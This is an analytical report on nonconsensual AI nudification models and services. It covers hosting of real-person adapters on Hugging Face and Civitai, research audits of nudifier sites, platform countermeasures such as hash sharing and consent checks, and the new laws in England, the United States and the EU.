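Hugging Face's policy bans sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown. Hawkins and colleagues also quote a ban on any content published without that consent, which would cover nearly every model of a real person they found there. But in July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that nothing in the policy explicitly forbade such models. The wording may have changed, or the two sources may have disagreed about whether a model counts as content showing a person. A rule that explicitly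 covers models of real people, as Civitai's now does, avoids this ambiguity.

At the end of 2024, models of real people were much rarer on Hugging Face than on Civitai. They made up 197 of the 5,158 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants that Hawkins's team examined on Hugging Face, compared with 1,884 of 10,191 on Civitai. Civitai's larger audience for celebrity adapters is a likelier explanation than better enforcement by Hugging Face, which the researchers thought mostly reacted to complaints.

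After Civitai announced its ban, volunteers organised to save the models and uploaded many of them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". 404 Media traced more than 5,000 of them using Wagner and Cetinić's list of deleted models. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the models still there more than a week later, including at least one intended for sexual images of a teenage-looking likeness of an actress.

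Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, but users could see little in these uploads that would prompt a report. Wang's team examined 942 Hugging Face collections that held files for the archive. About 80% had no description or a blank one, and only 12% carried the site's label for adult material. A woman searching for her own name would not find an adapter listed as a test.

#### Demos that run on its own servers

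Hugging Face also runs Spaces, free demonstrations that let visitors try a model in a web browser. For *Unmoderated by Design*, a report by the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used an AI model to read the code of popular Spaces. Only 3% checked the finished image or video, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. They also tested nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces on a picture of an invented person, and seven undressed her.

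To learn what visitors wanted, the team then set up its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests, and another AI model classified 73% of them as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 650) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% concerned a minor.

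Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. It could also be too high, because everyone received an error and a user who reworded a failed request would be counted again for each attempt. The team also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. The experiment is good evidence that many visitors try to use ordinary image-editing demos for nudification, but the exact share is uncertain.

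The findings drew political attention. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities. In Washington, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter asking Hugging Face how it had reviewed image-editing Spaces before they became public. The company has more control over Spaces than over downloaded models because it can block an image generated in a Space before the visitor sees it.

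### What happened to the removed models

Several figures describe copying and survival, and they are easy to confuse because each is a share of something different.

| Finding | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 40.76% copied from another platform | 23,947 models for prohibited or restricted uses | Wang and colleagues |
| 11.99% banned at the source but still available | 8,318 such models on one archive | Wang and colleagues |
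| 63.0% deleted at the source at least once | Sexual models on one archive that 4chan users had linked to | Cui and colleagues |
| About 10% uploaded again to Hugging Face | At least 50,000 models of real people that Civitai had deleted | 404 Media |

The first figure overstates how common copying is on ordinary platforms. It counts 9,760 models, but 8,318 of them come from the archive, where every model is a copy. On the other seven platforms, only 1,442 of 15,629 models (9%) had a label showing that the platform had copied them.

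The 11.99% is a share of the archive only and represents 997 models, all originally from Civitai, or about 4% of the whole collection. Wang's team did not count how many models Civitai had banned in total, so this figure can't be read as the share of banned models that survived. Most of the models in the study do not depict a real person.

Cui and colleagues started from working links that 4chan users had posted in early 2026. Their 63.0% is therefore not a survival rate either, because the sample excluded any model that had disappeared completely. The figure is probably higher than Wang's because people are most likely to link to an archive when the original has gone. About 60% of the sexual models in Cui's sample were also adapters of particular people, which Civitai no longer allows.

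404 Media's figure, the closest to a survival rate, is that roughly one in ten of the deleted models was back on a major platform within about two months. Both numbers behind this figure are minimums, and the search could not find copies in private groups or on other websites, so the share that survived was probably higher.

#### The transfer on 24 April

The timing of one large transfer suggests that a stricter rule can prompt copying almost immediately. Of the models in Wang's collection created in April 2025, 61.87% were on the archive, and 78.91% of those had arrived from Civitai on 24 April, the day after the first policy change. Given the 451 models created on Civitai itself that month, these percentages imply that at least about 570 models moved that day.

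Wang and colleagues suggest that Civitai's new rules may have influenced where makers chose to publish. So many arrivals on one day look more like a bulk import by a few people than separate decisions by hundreds of makers, though the rules could still have prompted the import.

New models for prohibited or restricted uses continued to appear on Civitai at almost the same rate, with 446 in May. This does not show whether the ban on depicting real people had an effect, because Civitai announced it only nine days before the end of the month.

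### Did users move to 4chan?

Mentions of adapters, models and other resources in the 4chan thread rose briefly in July and August 2025. Medeiros and colleagues say the rise may mean that Civitai's ban pushed resource sharing to 4chan. Later in the paper they write, less cautiously, that community members shift to other tools when a platform changes its rules.

The rise is weak evidence of displacement. The data start on 9 June, 18 days after Civitai's announcement, so they include no month from before the ban for comparison. June also has only 22 days of data, so July's total would have been about 40% higher even if the daily number of posts mentioning resources had stayed the same. The later fall shows that the number of days covered doesn't explain all of the change, but it also means that any displacement the chart captured was short-lived.

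The timing does not fit especially well either. Volunteers were already copying models in May, so one might expect users who had lost their usual source to have asked for help in June, though some may not have noticed the loss until they wanted a particular adapter. The researchers also counted every kind of resource, including interfaces and advice on hardware, so a new video model or a popular guide could have caused part of the increase.

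A better test would count links to the deleted adapters, starting several months before the ban, and compare them with links to models that Civitai still allowed. If only links to the deleted adapters increased, displacement would be the likely explanation. The re-uploads on Hugging Face show that files moved, but nobody has shown how many of Civitai's users followed them.

### Who lost access

404 Media expected the ban to hamper the abuse significantly, "at least temporarily". That seems right for casual users. Before the ban, anyone could type an actress's name into Civitai's search box and choose from adapters with sample pictures. Volunteers had uploaded copies to Hugging Face under generic titles, so a search for her name there would not find them, and users now had to know that an archive existed and where to look.

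The archive's higher download counts do not show that people use it more than they used Civitai. Forbidden-use models averaged 23,023 downloads on the archive, compared with 1,549 on Civitai. But the archive links to files on other companies' servers, so its figures may include downloads from the original platforms. A single model with 19 million downloads also accounts for about a tenth of the archive's average.

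The ban probably did little for private people, because someone who has one photograph of a classmate does not need an adapter of her.

### How concentrated the supply is

In Hawkins's study, the busiest uploader posted 975 celebrity models, only 2.8% of the total, and accounts with a single model contributed another 4%. The remaining 93% came from about 1,400 accounts that averaged 23 models each, so the typical celebrity model came from a committed hobbyist.

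Wang's wider collection was similar. It came from 7,372 accounts, of which 14 had published more than 100 models each.

Some accounts belong to larger operations. By following shared links and contact details, Wang's team connected 668 models on three platforms, nearly all through two documents, a price list for new adapters and one showing 914 finished commissions. The models were mostly for pornography and copyrighted characters, so this was not mainly a nudification business. Another group used 40 pornographic and deepfake models to advertise a service for running fake social media accounts. A platform that investigates such links can act against a whole operation instead of waiting for complaints about each model.

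The supply of archived copies is more concentrated. The archive linked to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, all uploaded by 424 accounts. Those files belonged to 2,099 models, only about a quarter of the forbidden-use models on the archive. Hugging Face could review the 424 accounts by hand in a few days.

Two of the uploaders' collections held the same 9,982 files, and Wang's team had identified only 365 of these files as models for prohibited or restricted uses. Many of the others may be harmless work that somebody wanted to preserve, so a fair review would remove individual files rather than everything the uploaders had shared.

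People also find models through only a few sources. Cui and colleagues found that 98.7% of the sexual models users shared on 4chan came through a single archive. Closing the archive would break most of the links to these models, but the files would remain where they are hosted and someone could build another index.

### Checks before publication

Cui and colleagues conclude that platforms should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication, because deletion comes too late. Civitai's experience with CSAM supports this conclusion. By early 2025 the company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and was removing five to ten published ones a month. Hawkins's team found no models on the site for generating photorealistic images of minors.

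These figures show that a platform can stop some uploads, but they don't show what share it catches. Hawkins's team looked at names, tags and descriptions, and few people would openly label a model as illegal. Civitai may also have found this rule easier to enforce than a rule on adults, because it did not have to ask about consent.

A simple check of the listing would catch many uploaders, because most want strangers to find their models. Wang's team read the names of all 23,947 models and found only 66 with disguised sexual or violent terms. Uploaders may disguise their uploads when enforcement improves, as the volunteers on Hugging Face did, but they then need another way to tell people what the file is.

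When a file has no useful description, a platform has to examine the model itself. Tests on adapters have shown promising results but have also produced false alarms. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes combining several checks that don't generate images, so that an error in one is less likely to decide the outcome. The paper leaves controlled experiments to future work.

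Hosted demos are easier to test because the platform can run them with a picture of an invented adult. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (August 2026) described a prototype that does this automatically and had found Hugging Face Spaces that could make nudified images. Hugging Face could run such a test before a Space goes public and after each update, although a developer could still connect the Space to a different model later.

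### Shared lists of file fingerprints

Platforms could also tell one another what they have removed. Wang and colleagues recommend that they share identifiers or hashes of models that break their rules. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, which works like a fingerprint. Civitai identifies its models with a common type called SHA-256, which has $2^{256}$ possible values. The chance that any two different files among $N$ have the same code by accident is about

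$$P \approx \frac{N^2}{2^{257}}$$

For the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face in July 2026, $P$ is less than one in $10^{64}$, so a match is practically certain to be an exact copy. Checking for a match takes almost no computing power. The list does not need to include pictures, and its codes do not reveal the names of the people depicted.

The main weakness is that even the smallest change to a file gives it a completely different code. A new adapter of the same woman would also not match anything on a shared list. But many copies so far seem to have been exact, since 404 Media used the codes to trace models that Civitai had deleted. Archivists have some reason to leave files unchanged, because they use the same codes to match a copy to its original listing. If Hugging Face had checked uploads against Civitai's deletions in May 2025, it could probably have stopped much of the first wave.

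No platform has published the results of such a scheme for image models, so its long-term effect is unknown. Uploaders would probably start altering files once they noticed the blocks. Methods that compare what adapters have learned might recognise altered copies, but researchers have tested them for sorting adapters into categories, not for matching an altered copy to its original.

A shared list would also have to record why a platform removed each model. All seven platforms whose rules Wang's team compared prohibit or restrict models of real people, so they could share those entries easily. They disagree about other sexual content, and if every platform automatically removed each listed model, the strictest platform's rules would apply to all of them. Model makers would need a way to appeal, since one platform's mistake could otherwise remove a lawful model from every platform. The platforms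 would have to keep the list private, because people could use it to look for deleted models.

### Proof of consent and account bans

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that platforms require uploaders to state whether the person depicted consented and to provide evidence before publication. They found no mention of consent in the Hugging Face descriptions of real-person models they examined, so a strict rule would have excluded all of those models unless the uploaders could obtain permission.

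A tick-box would achieve much less, because anyone can tick it. Reliable evidence would have to come from the person depicted, for instance through an identity check and direct confirmation, and the platform would then have to protect those records. The person should also specify what the permission covers. An actor who agrees to an adapter for a film's costume designs has not agreed to sexual images, and once others can download the adapter, the platform cannot limit it to the agreed use. Private sharing with named colleagues would suit such projects better than a public listing.

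The other measure Hawkins's team proposes is banning accounts, which would work best against people who repeatedly upload banned files. On a site with free registration, a banned user can open another account, so bans need support from fingerprint checks or limits on new accounts. For example, Hugging Face could require a description of each model before a new account publishes hundreds of image adapters. Of the 942 collections that held archived files, about a third contained more than 100 model files each, and most had no description. Such a rule would take an honest researcher a few minutes to follow, but the volunteers would have to identify the people in their models or lie about them.

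## Laws against the tools and the problems of enforcing them

Platforms and payment companies can choose to stop dealing with nudification, but a company that profits from it will probably continue until a law stops it. Most early laws covered only the finished image. Under them, a boy who posted a nudified image of a classmate might have committed an offence, but the owner of the website that made it probably had not. Since 2025, lawmakers in Britain, a few American states and the European Union have begun to ban the tools too.

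### Five acts a law can cover

Mai and colleagues distinguish five acts: making an image, possessing it, distributing it, supplying a tool or service that makes it, and supplying instructions. Few places ban all five, and the law is usually stricter if the person shown is a child.

| Act | Person shown | England and Wales | US federal law | US states | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making an image | Adult | Yes | No | Varies | In part |
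| Making an image | Child | Yes | Yes, with limits | Most states | Yes |
| Possessing it | Adult | No | No | Varies | No common rule |
| Possessing it | Child | Yes | In part | Varies | Yes |
| Distributing it | Adult | Yes | Yes | Varies | In part |
| Distributing it | Child | Yes | Yes, with limits | Most states | Yes |
| Supplying a tool or service | Adult | Yes | No | Texas, Minnesota | Yes |
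| Supplying a tool or service | Child | Yes, but not in force by summer 2026 | No | Texas, Tennessee, Minnesota | Yes |
| Supplying instructions | Adult | No | No | No | No common rule |
| Supplying instructions | Child | Yes, by banning possession | No | No | No common rule |

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that wholly synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or show a real, identifiable child. The ruling limits federal law mainly for pictures of invented children, because a nudified photograph of a real girl shows an identifiable child.

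Most of the EU entries on images depend on two directives, which require each member state to pass matching criminal laws. The 2011 directive covers CSAM. The 2024 directive covers publishing a manipulated picture that makes someone appear to take part in sexually explicit activity, if serious harm is likely. Member states have until June 2027 to implement it. The 2024 directive may not cover a picture that only shows a woman naked, though national law can be stricter.

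None of these laws bans instructions for nudifying adults. The "educators" on 4chan who explain how to train an adapter on an acquaintance may therefore not be committing an offence, unless a court treats them as accomplices to someone else's crime.

### England and Wales

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult who does not consent, unless the maker reasonably believes they do. The image must look like a photograph or film of that person, but the maker does not have to show it to anyone. Commencement regulations signed in January 2026 brought this offence and a second one, requesting such an image, into force on 6 February. If a man in England posts a colleague's photograph on a forum and asks for a nude version, the request itself may now be an offence.

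Since 29 June 2026, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has made it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which is broad enough to include an adapter file. It counts as a generator if it is for creating such images or for "facilitating" their creation. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and prosecutors can charge directors and managers who consented to a company's offence.

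Under the English rules, prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider that the defendant made or supplied the tool for nudification. They do not have to prove what the defendant was thinking, so the owner of a nudification site who sincerely regards it as harmless fun can still be guilty. Mai and colleagues describe the rules as intent-based, but the wording depends more on how an outside observer would see the tool.

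Consent appears only in a defence, under which defendants can escape conviction if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without the depicted person's consent. Someone who sells software for adults to make nude pictures of themselves therefore has to be ready to show how they kept out other people's photographs. A website could check identities, but it is hard to say what steps are reasonable for someone who puts a file online and has no further contact with it.

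A platform that hosts users' files commits no offence by storing a generator if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it and removed it promptly on finding out. This gives model-hosting platforms a good reason to answer complaints but much less reason to search for generators, since they will seldom know they are hosting one unless they search.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates a separate offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool for generating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister explained that the images were already illegal but the fine-tuned models that help people make them were not. The prosecution must show that someone made or adapted the tool "for use" in creating such images. People who possessed or supplied it have a defence if they neither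 knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. The offence still had no start date in the summer of 2026.

England and Wales also ban possessing manuals on sexually abusing children, and the 2026 Act extends that offence to advice on creating abuse images. There is no equivalent offence for manuals on nudifying adults.

### The United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to distribute nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, but not to create or possess them. It also requires platforms to act on a valid removal request within 48 hours and to make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

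The deadline is useful because an image can spread through a school in an afternoon. But the victim has to find the picture before requesting its removal, and may have to make another request for an altered copy. A woman could also demand that a model-hosting platform remove an explicit sample picture of her, but the Act gives her no obvious way to have the adapter it advertises removed, because the duty covers images and an adapter is not one.

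Britain now also has a 48-hour rule, while the EU sets no fixed deadline, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of women in the European Parliament.

Three states have gone beyond the federal law and banned some of the tools, as Mai and colleagues describe:

- The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM, and extends to NCII.
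- Tennessee's HB 0769 makes it a crime to knowingly produce, possess or distribute a tool designed for the purpose of creating CSAM.
- Minnesota's HF 1606 forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, software or other service to let users nudify a picture of an identifiable person, to do it for them, or to advertise such a service.

### The EU ban

The EU's AI Act is mainly a product-safety law, but it also bans a few uses of AI outright. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added nudification and CSAM to the banned list from 2 December 2026. For adults, the ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent.

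The ban prohibits suppliers from offering two kinds of system. The first is a system intended to make such material. The second is a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This second rule is aimed at general-purpose products, including chatbots. Suppliers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them.

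The safeguards listed in the regulation's preamble include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The preamble gives no figure for what is sufficient. A service intended for intimate images of real people must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate those people's consent.

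The ban on use applies only to people who use a system to make the forbidden material. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who nudifies a classmate's photo at home therefore falls under national criminal law rather than the Act, even if the website he used is illegal.

Many humiliating pictures also fall outside the ban. It covers exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, but not partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. An ordinary bikini picture is therefore lawful under this rule, though bikinis and other sexualised outfits were among the most common requests to Grok. Lawmakers had a reason to stop there, since a broader rule could ban software for trying on swimwear, but women whose photographs are sexualised in this way must rely on other laws.

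### How the tests apply to three tools

The laws use four main tests for a forbidden tool: what its maker intended, what it was designed for, what it does, and whether it has adequate safeguards. The table below applies them to a general image model, an adapter that reproduces a real woman's likeness but isn't labelled as sexual, and a website that undresses an uploaded photograph in one click. The answers are interpretations of the legal texts, because there is almost no case law yet.

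| Law and test | General image model | Identity adapter | One-click website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas: sole intent | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if its only purpose is nudification |
| Tennessee: design, for CSAM only | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if designed for CSAM |
| England and Wales, adults: a reasonable person's view, with a safeguards defence | Probably not covered | Depends on where and how the maker shares it | Covered |
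| Minnesota: function, with an exception for skill | Depends on how much skill users need | Probably not covered alone | Covered |
| EU: intended purpose, or foreseeable output without safeguards | Covered as a hosted product without safeguards; unclear as bare weights | Unclear | Covered |

A general model easily passes a test of intent or design because its developer can point to other uses, such as landscapes and film storyboards. A developer who had taken no precautions could make the same defense. The EU test is the only one that directly considers what the developer did to prevent abuse.

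The EU test's effect on open-weight models depends on two unsettled questions. First, a court would have to decide whether adding an adapter is a "significant technical modification". If it is, the developer is responsible only for the model as released, but if it is not, the developer of almost any capable open model might be responsible for what adapters do with it. Second, the ban may not cover a file of weights until somebody builds software around it, because the AI Act treats a model as one component of an AI system, which also needs other parts such as a user interface.

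Koever (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that under EU rules, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as a new system. This would apply readily to a company that turns an open model into a nudification service. How it applies to a hobbyist who gives away an adapter is less clear, because the AI Act's rules on placing products on the market concern commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

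The identity adapter is the hardest case. Under England's law the circumstances can matter, so the same file could be lawful on a film fan's page and illegal in a thread where people exchange sexual images of actresses. That seems right, but it means the police need evidence of how the maker shared the file. The Texas and Tennessee laws are even less likely to cover the adapter, because it has innocent uses and may contain nothing sexual.

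The word "sole" in the Texas law could matter a great deal for one-click websites. Several of the sites that Gibson and colleagues examined also changed the clothes in a photograph, and an operator could argue that this is a separate, lawful purpose. A court might reject the argument if almost every customer paid for nudity, but prosecutors would first have to get the records. The laws in England, Minnesota and the EU avoid this problem because adding another feature does not exempt a nudification tool.

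### Minnesota's exception for skill

HF 1606 does not apply to services that require the "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill by a human creator". This exempts ordinary photo editors such as Photoshop, which a patient artist could use to paint a nude body onto a photograph but which few people would want to ban for that reason. The law instead targets tools that let anyone make hundreds of images with little effort.

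The skill needed to use a program can change even when the program does not. A beginner may need several evenings to learn a local interface, but much less time if someone with the necessary skill supplies a saved workflow. On one reading of the law, the interface's developer, without having changed it, now owns software that lets unskilled users nudify people.

Prompt writing is another unclear case. A user who spends an hour refining a description has put in some work, but next year's model may produce the same result from a single sentence. Operators could also add a fiddly step, such as drawing around the clothes, and claim that it requires artistic skill. The word "substantial" should help a court reject that claim.

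The exception may also exempt some of the people who do most to spread the abuse. It is not clear that a provider on 4chan who uses considerable skill to make pictures for strangers owns or controls a service within the meaning of Minnesota's law. England's offence of creating an image covers that person more directly, regardless of how difficult the tool is to use.

### The first audit of the EU ban

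On the morning of 2 December, hours after the EU's ban took effect, Alexios Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz checked the ten most visited nudification websites and found that nine were still reachable from Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The websites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total.

Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article on the findings, reports that Shultz said the ban was still working as a recommendation. That was fair on the first day, but no regulator could have investigated a site and ordered it to close within a few hours. The audit shows that most of the operators had not withdrawn voluntarily, although the EU had published the rules more than four months earlier, but it cannot show whether enforcement will work.

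The researchers also tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of an invented woman. None rejected it because of its content. Without payment, eight began to undress it and six showed a nude result. The main safeguard seemed to be a box in which users confirmed that they had consent, which falls well short of the reliable proof described in the regulation's preamble.

Because the test avoided creating an intimate image of a real person, it did not directly show a breach of the ban, which protects only identifiable people. An operator could claim that its system would have blocked a real woman's photograph. This is hard to believe, because software cannot determine from a portrait alone whether the person shown consented or even exists. Mantzarlis argues that to settle the question, regulators need either to see how the sites process uploads or to have a legal way to test them with donated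 photographs.

At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The labels could be wrong, but they support the suspicion that nudification websites run on the same open models that hobbyists download.

### Who has to enforce it

National authorities do most of the enforcement. Germany has given the job to its Federal Network Agency, which received more than 40 new posts for its AI work, according to Koever. Belgium, Austria and Croatia had not yet appointed an authority, according to a report cited in the WIRED article. The European Commission supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms, so it would handle a chatbot such as Grok on X.

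A company that breaks the ban can be fined €35 million or 7% of its annual turnover (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The AI Act also applies to suppliers outside the EU (legal text in Osborne Clarke, 2026, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*), but fines are hard to collect from them because a company with no European office, staff or bank account can ignore the penalty. Bot Mutiny reports that eight of the ten sites in the audit are run from outside the EU.

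England has a similar problem. Its generator offence covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies, but most operators are neither. Prosecutors might argue that a foreign website supplies its service in England when it serves a customer there. Even if a court agreed, prosecutors would still have to identify the owner and bring that person to trial.

Authorities may therefore have more success approaching the companies that keep a site online. Shultz and colleagues want the law to require app stores, hosts, payment firms and domain registrars to check their customers. They also want the EU ban to cover "gateway" sites, which promote nudification tools without running one. The ban's wording does not clearly cover these sites because they supply no AI system. The researchers searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 22 on gateway pages, which placed a link to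 a tool beside the politician's biography or portrait.

### Whether the picture shows an identifiable person

If the picture depicts an adult, it must show a real, identifiable person. This is easy to establish for most altered photographs. If the original is found, a matching face, pose and background will usually be enough.

A wholly generated scene is more difficult, because an adapter may reproduce someone's likeness only approximately. Mai and colleagues note that official guidance does not specify how similar the face has to be, or whether identification software has to reach similar decisions to a human investigator. They cite a study that used a similarity score to match synthetic faces to real ones in the training data. When people reviewed the matches, they found that some contained no visible face, and they disagreed about others. A high score can therefore help find a possible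 match, but it is weak proof that the faces do match.

Investigators can also compare tattoos, skin marks and hand veins to identify people in ordinary photographs. This is less likely to work for nudified images, because the model generated most of the body. A tattoo on an unaltered part of the photograph could help to identify the victim, but a missing birthmark on a generated torso is not evidence of who the victim is or isn't.

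The name an offender attached to a picture may be better evidence of whom he meant to depict than the face is. A caption that includes a woman's workplace makes his intent fairly clear, but a court would still have to decide whether a poor likeness is an image of her.

### Whether model weights count as images

If an adapter legally counted as a collection of images, police could use existing laws against it without a special offence for generators. British and American guidance already treats data that someone can convert into a picture as equivalent to the picture, so an offender cannot escape a possession charge by compressing files into an archive.

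An archive, however, returns the exact pictures put into it. Image weights store what the model learned from many pictures, and the model can usually make new pictures without being able to return the originals. Mai and colleagues cite a study of a base model that looked for near-copies of 350,000 heavily duplicated training images and found only 109, or about 0.03%. More of the training images may be recoverable from adapters, because their makers train them intensively on few pictures, and some research has partly reconstructed training images of a person from adapter weights.

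If the law treated all model weights as images, millions of people who downloaded early versions of Stable Diffusion for harmless reasons might possess illegal images, because researchers found CSAM in a collection used to train those models. A separate offence for generators avoids this because it depends on what someone made or adapted the file to do. It also covers adapters that have memorised no particular picture.

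Whether an adapter counts as an image matters less for adult NCII in England, where possession is not an offence, than for removal requests. If a platform accepted that an adapter is equivalent to an image of the woman it depicts, she might be able to use an existing removal process.

### Tracing a picture to a model

Investigators may want to know which model made a picture so they can prove that a suspect created it, find the website responsible, or show a developer that its safeguards have failed. An invisible watermark can identify the model if the developer added one and it is still there. If police find a watermarked picture on a computer that also holds the matching model, that supports a charge of creating the picture but does not prove it, because the suspect could have downloaded the picture and used the same popular model for something else.

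When an image has no watermark, investigators can use a classifier, software that estimates which model made a picture from patterns in its pixels. Cui and colleagues did this for thousands of images on 4chan. They were estimating each model's overall share, so some errors mattered little, but an error in a criminal trial could lead to a wrongful conviction. A classifier can also identify only the models it was trained to recognize, and users constantly publish new variants.

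Altered photographs are particularly hard for AI detectors to identify. Most of the picture may still come from a camera, with AI-generated skin only where the clothes were, and Cui's team noted that detectors often classify the whole image as real. A platform that relies on an AI detector to find nudified images will therefore miss many of the kind that an ordinary victim is likely to face.

How much a detector's mistake matters depends on the law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the English law on sharing intimate images cover both real and synthetic pictures, so a victim does not have to prove that AI was involved. The English offence of creating a purported intimate image applies only if the picture is not simply a real photograph, and the clothed original is probably much better evidence of that than any detector. With CSAM, police could end up looking for physical abuse that never happened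 if a detector labels an AI image as real, and a child who is being abused could be left without help if it labels a real image as AI.

Researchers are also developing model fingerprints that would link a modified model to its parent or recognise a banned model after small changes. Mai and colleagues report that earlier methods, which relied on specially designed inputs, were easy to evade. Newer methods compare models' outputs and internal activity, but nobody has shown that they work after every kind of modification.

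### Testing tools without committing a crime

A law based on function or safeguards requires someone to check what a tool can do. Mai and colleagues cite a study in which researchers directly asked 155 face-swap services to make nude images, and 70% of the services complied. An app store could learn a lot from this kind of test.

Testing whether an AI model can generate CSAM may produce an illegal image. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act therefore creates a technology testing defence in England and Wales. It lets the government authorise chosen organisations to test AI for prohibited material without committing the offences this would otherwise involve. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that ministers must do this through regulations that Parliament approves in draft.

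The defence also covers adult NCII. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025) presented the wider scope as a way to protect women and girls in particular. The authorisation system was not yet running when Mai's team wrote its paper. The United States has no such defence. The EU regulation allows testing for CSAM if national law recognises it as legitimate, so a laboratory may need different legal advice in each country.

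A narrow list of authorised testers makes sense, since an offender could otherwise claim to be doing research. It may also exclude journalists and small research groups, who have found many of the failures so far. Authorised testers will still have to look at disturbing results, and the state's permission does not replace the consent of an adult whose photograph they use. Pictures of invented adults or donated photographs are better whenever the test can be done with them.

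### Free speech and overreach

Banning a tool restricts more than banning abusive pictures does, because many tools can also make lawful pictures. In the United States, this raises constitutional as well as practical problems. After the *Ashcroft* ruling, Congress limited its ban on synthetic CSAM to obscene depictions. A filter cannot fully determine from the pixels whether a depiction is obscene, because that depends on community standards, whether the depiction is patently offensive, and whether it has serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

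The case against adult nudification concerns what someone has done to an identifiable person without her consent, so a picture can be abusive without being obscene. A law limited to images of identifiable people also does not restrict the large amount of AI pornography that depicts nobody real. A law against tools is still open to legal challenge if it burdens those lawful images too, and a ban on every model capable of nudity would be hard to defend.

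The European Union argues in its regulation that the ban is a proportionate limit on free expression and business. The ban does not cover cartoons, non-realistic art, consensual images or tools with adequate safeguards. It also allows developers to work on a model's general abilities and medical software to show a patient's body. Satire is a harder case, because a cartoon of a naked president remains lawful while a realistic AI picture of the same scene does not, even if nobody could mistake it for a real event. This loss is probably acceptable, since satirists can make their point in other ways and a female politician has little protection if every abuser can call the picture a joke.

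According to Koever, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch warned that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse could paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. The rule that a person who modifies a model is responsible for the modified version partly answers this objection. The preamble also says that corrective measures should be reasonable for the way a system was released, including as open source. But a volunteer who cannot afford a lawyer would struggle to work out what counts as reasonable, so official examples of adequate safeguards for small projects would help.

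England's law creates a similar uncertainty for makers of local interfaces. An interface makes it easier to create images of every kind, including intimate ones, so the word "facilitating" could worry a cautious developer. The reasonable-person test should protect general software that nobody markets for nudification. If a prosecutor did satisfy that test, the developer would have to prove that they took all reasonable steps, which is hard for someone who cannot control what users do at home.

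Removal deadlines can endanger lawful images, because a platform that has 48 hours to judge a complaint may delete anything doubtful. A malicious complainant could use this to take down a performer's own pictures or a news report. Platforms can reduce the damage by restoring pictures after a successful appeal. A slower procedure would protect more lawful images, but it would also give strangers more time to copy abusive ones, which the woman in them could not undo.
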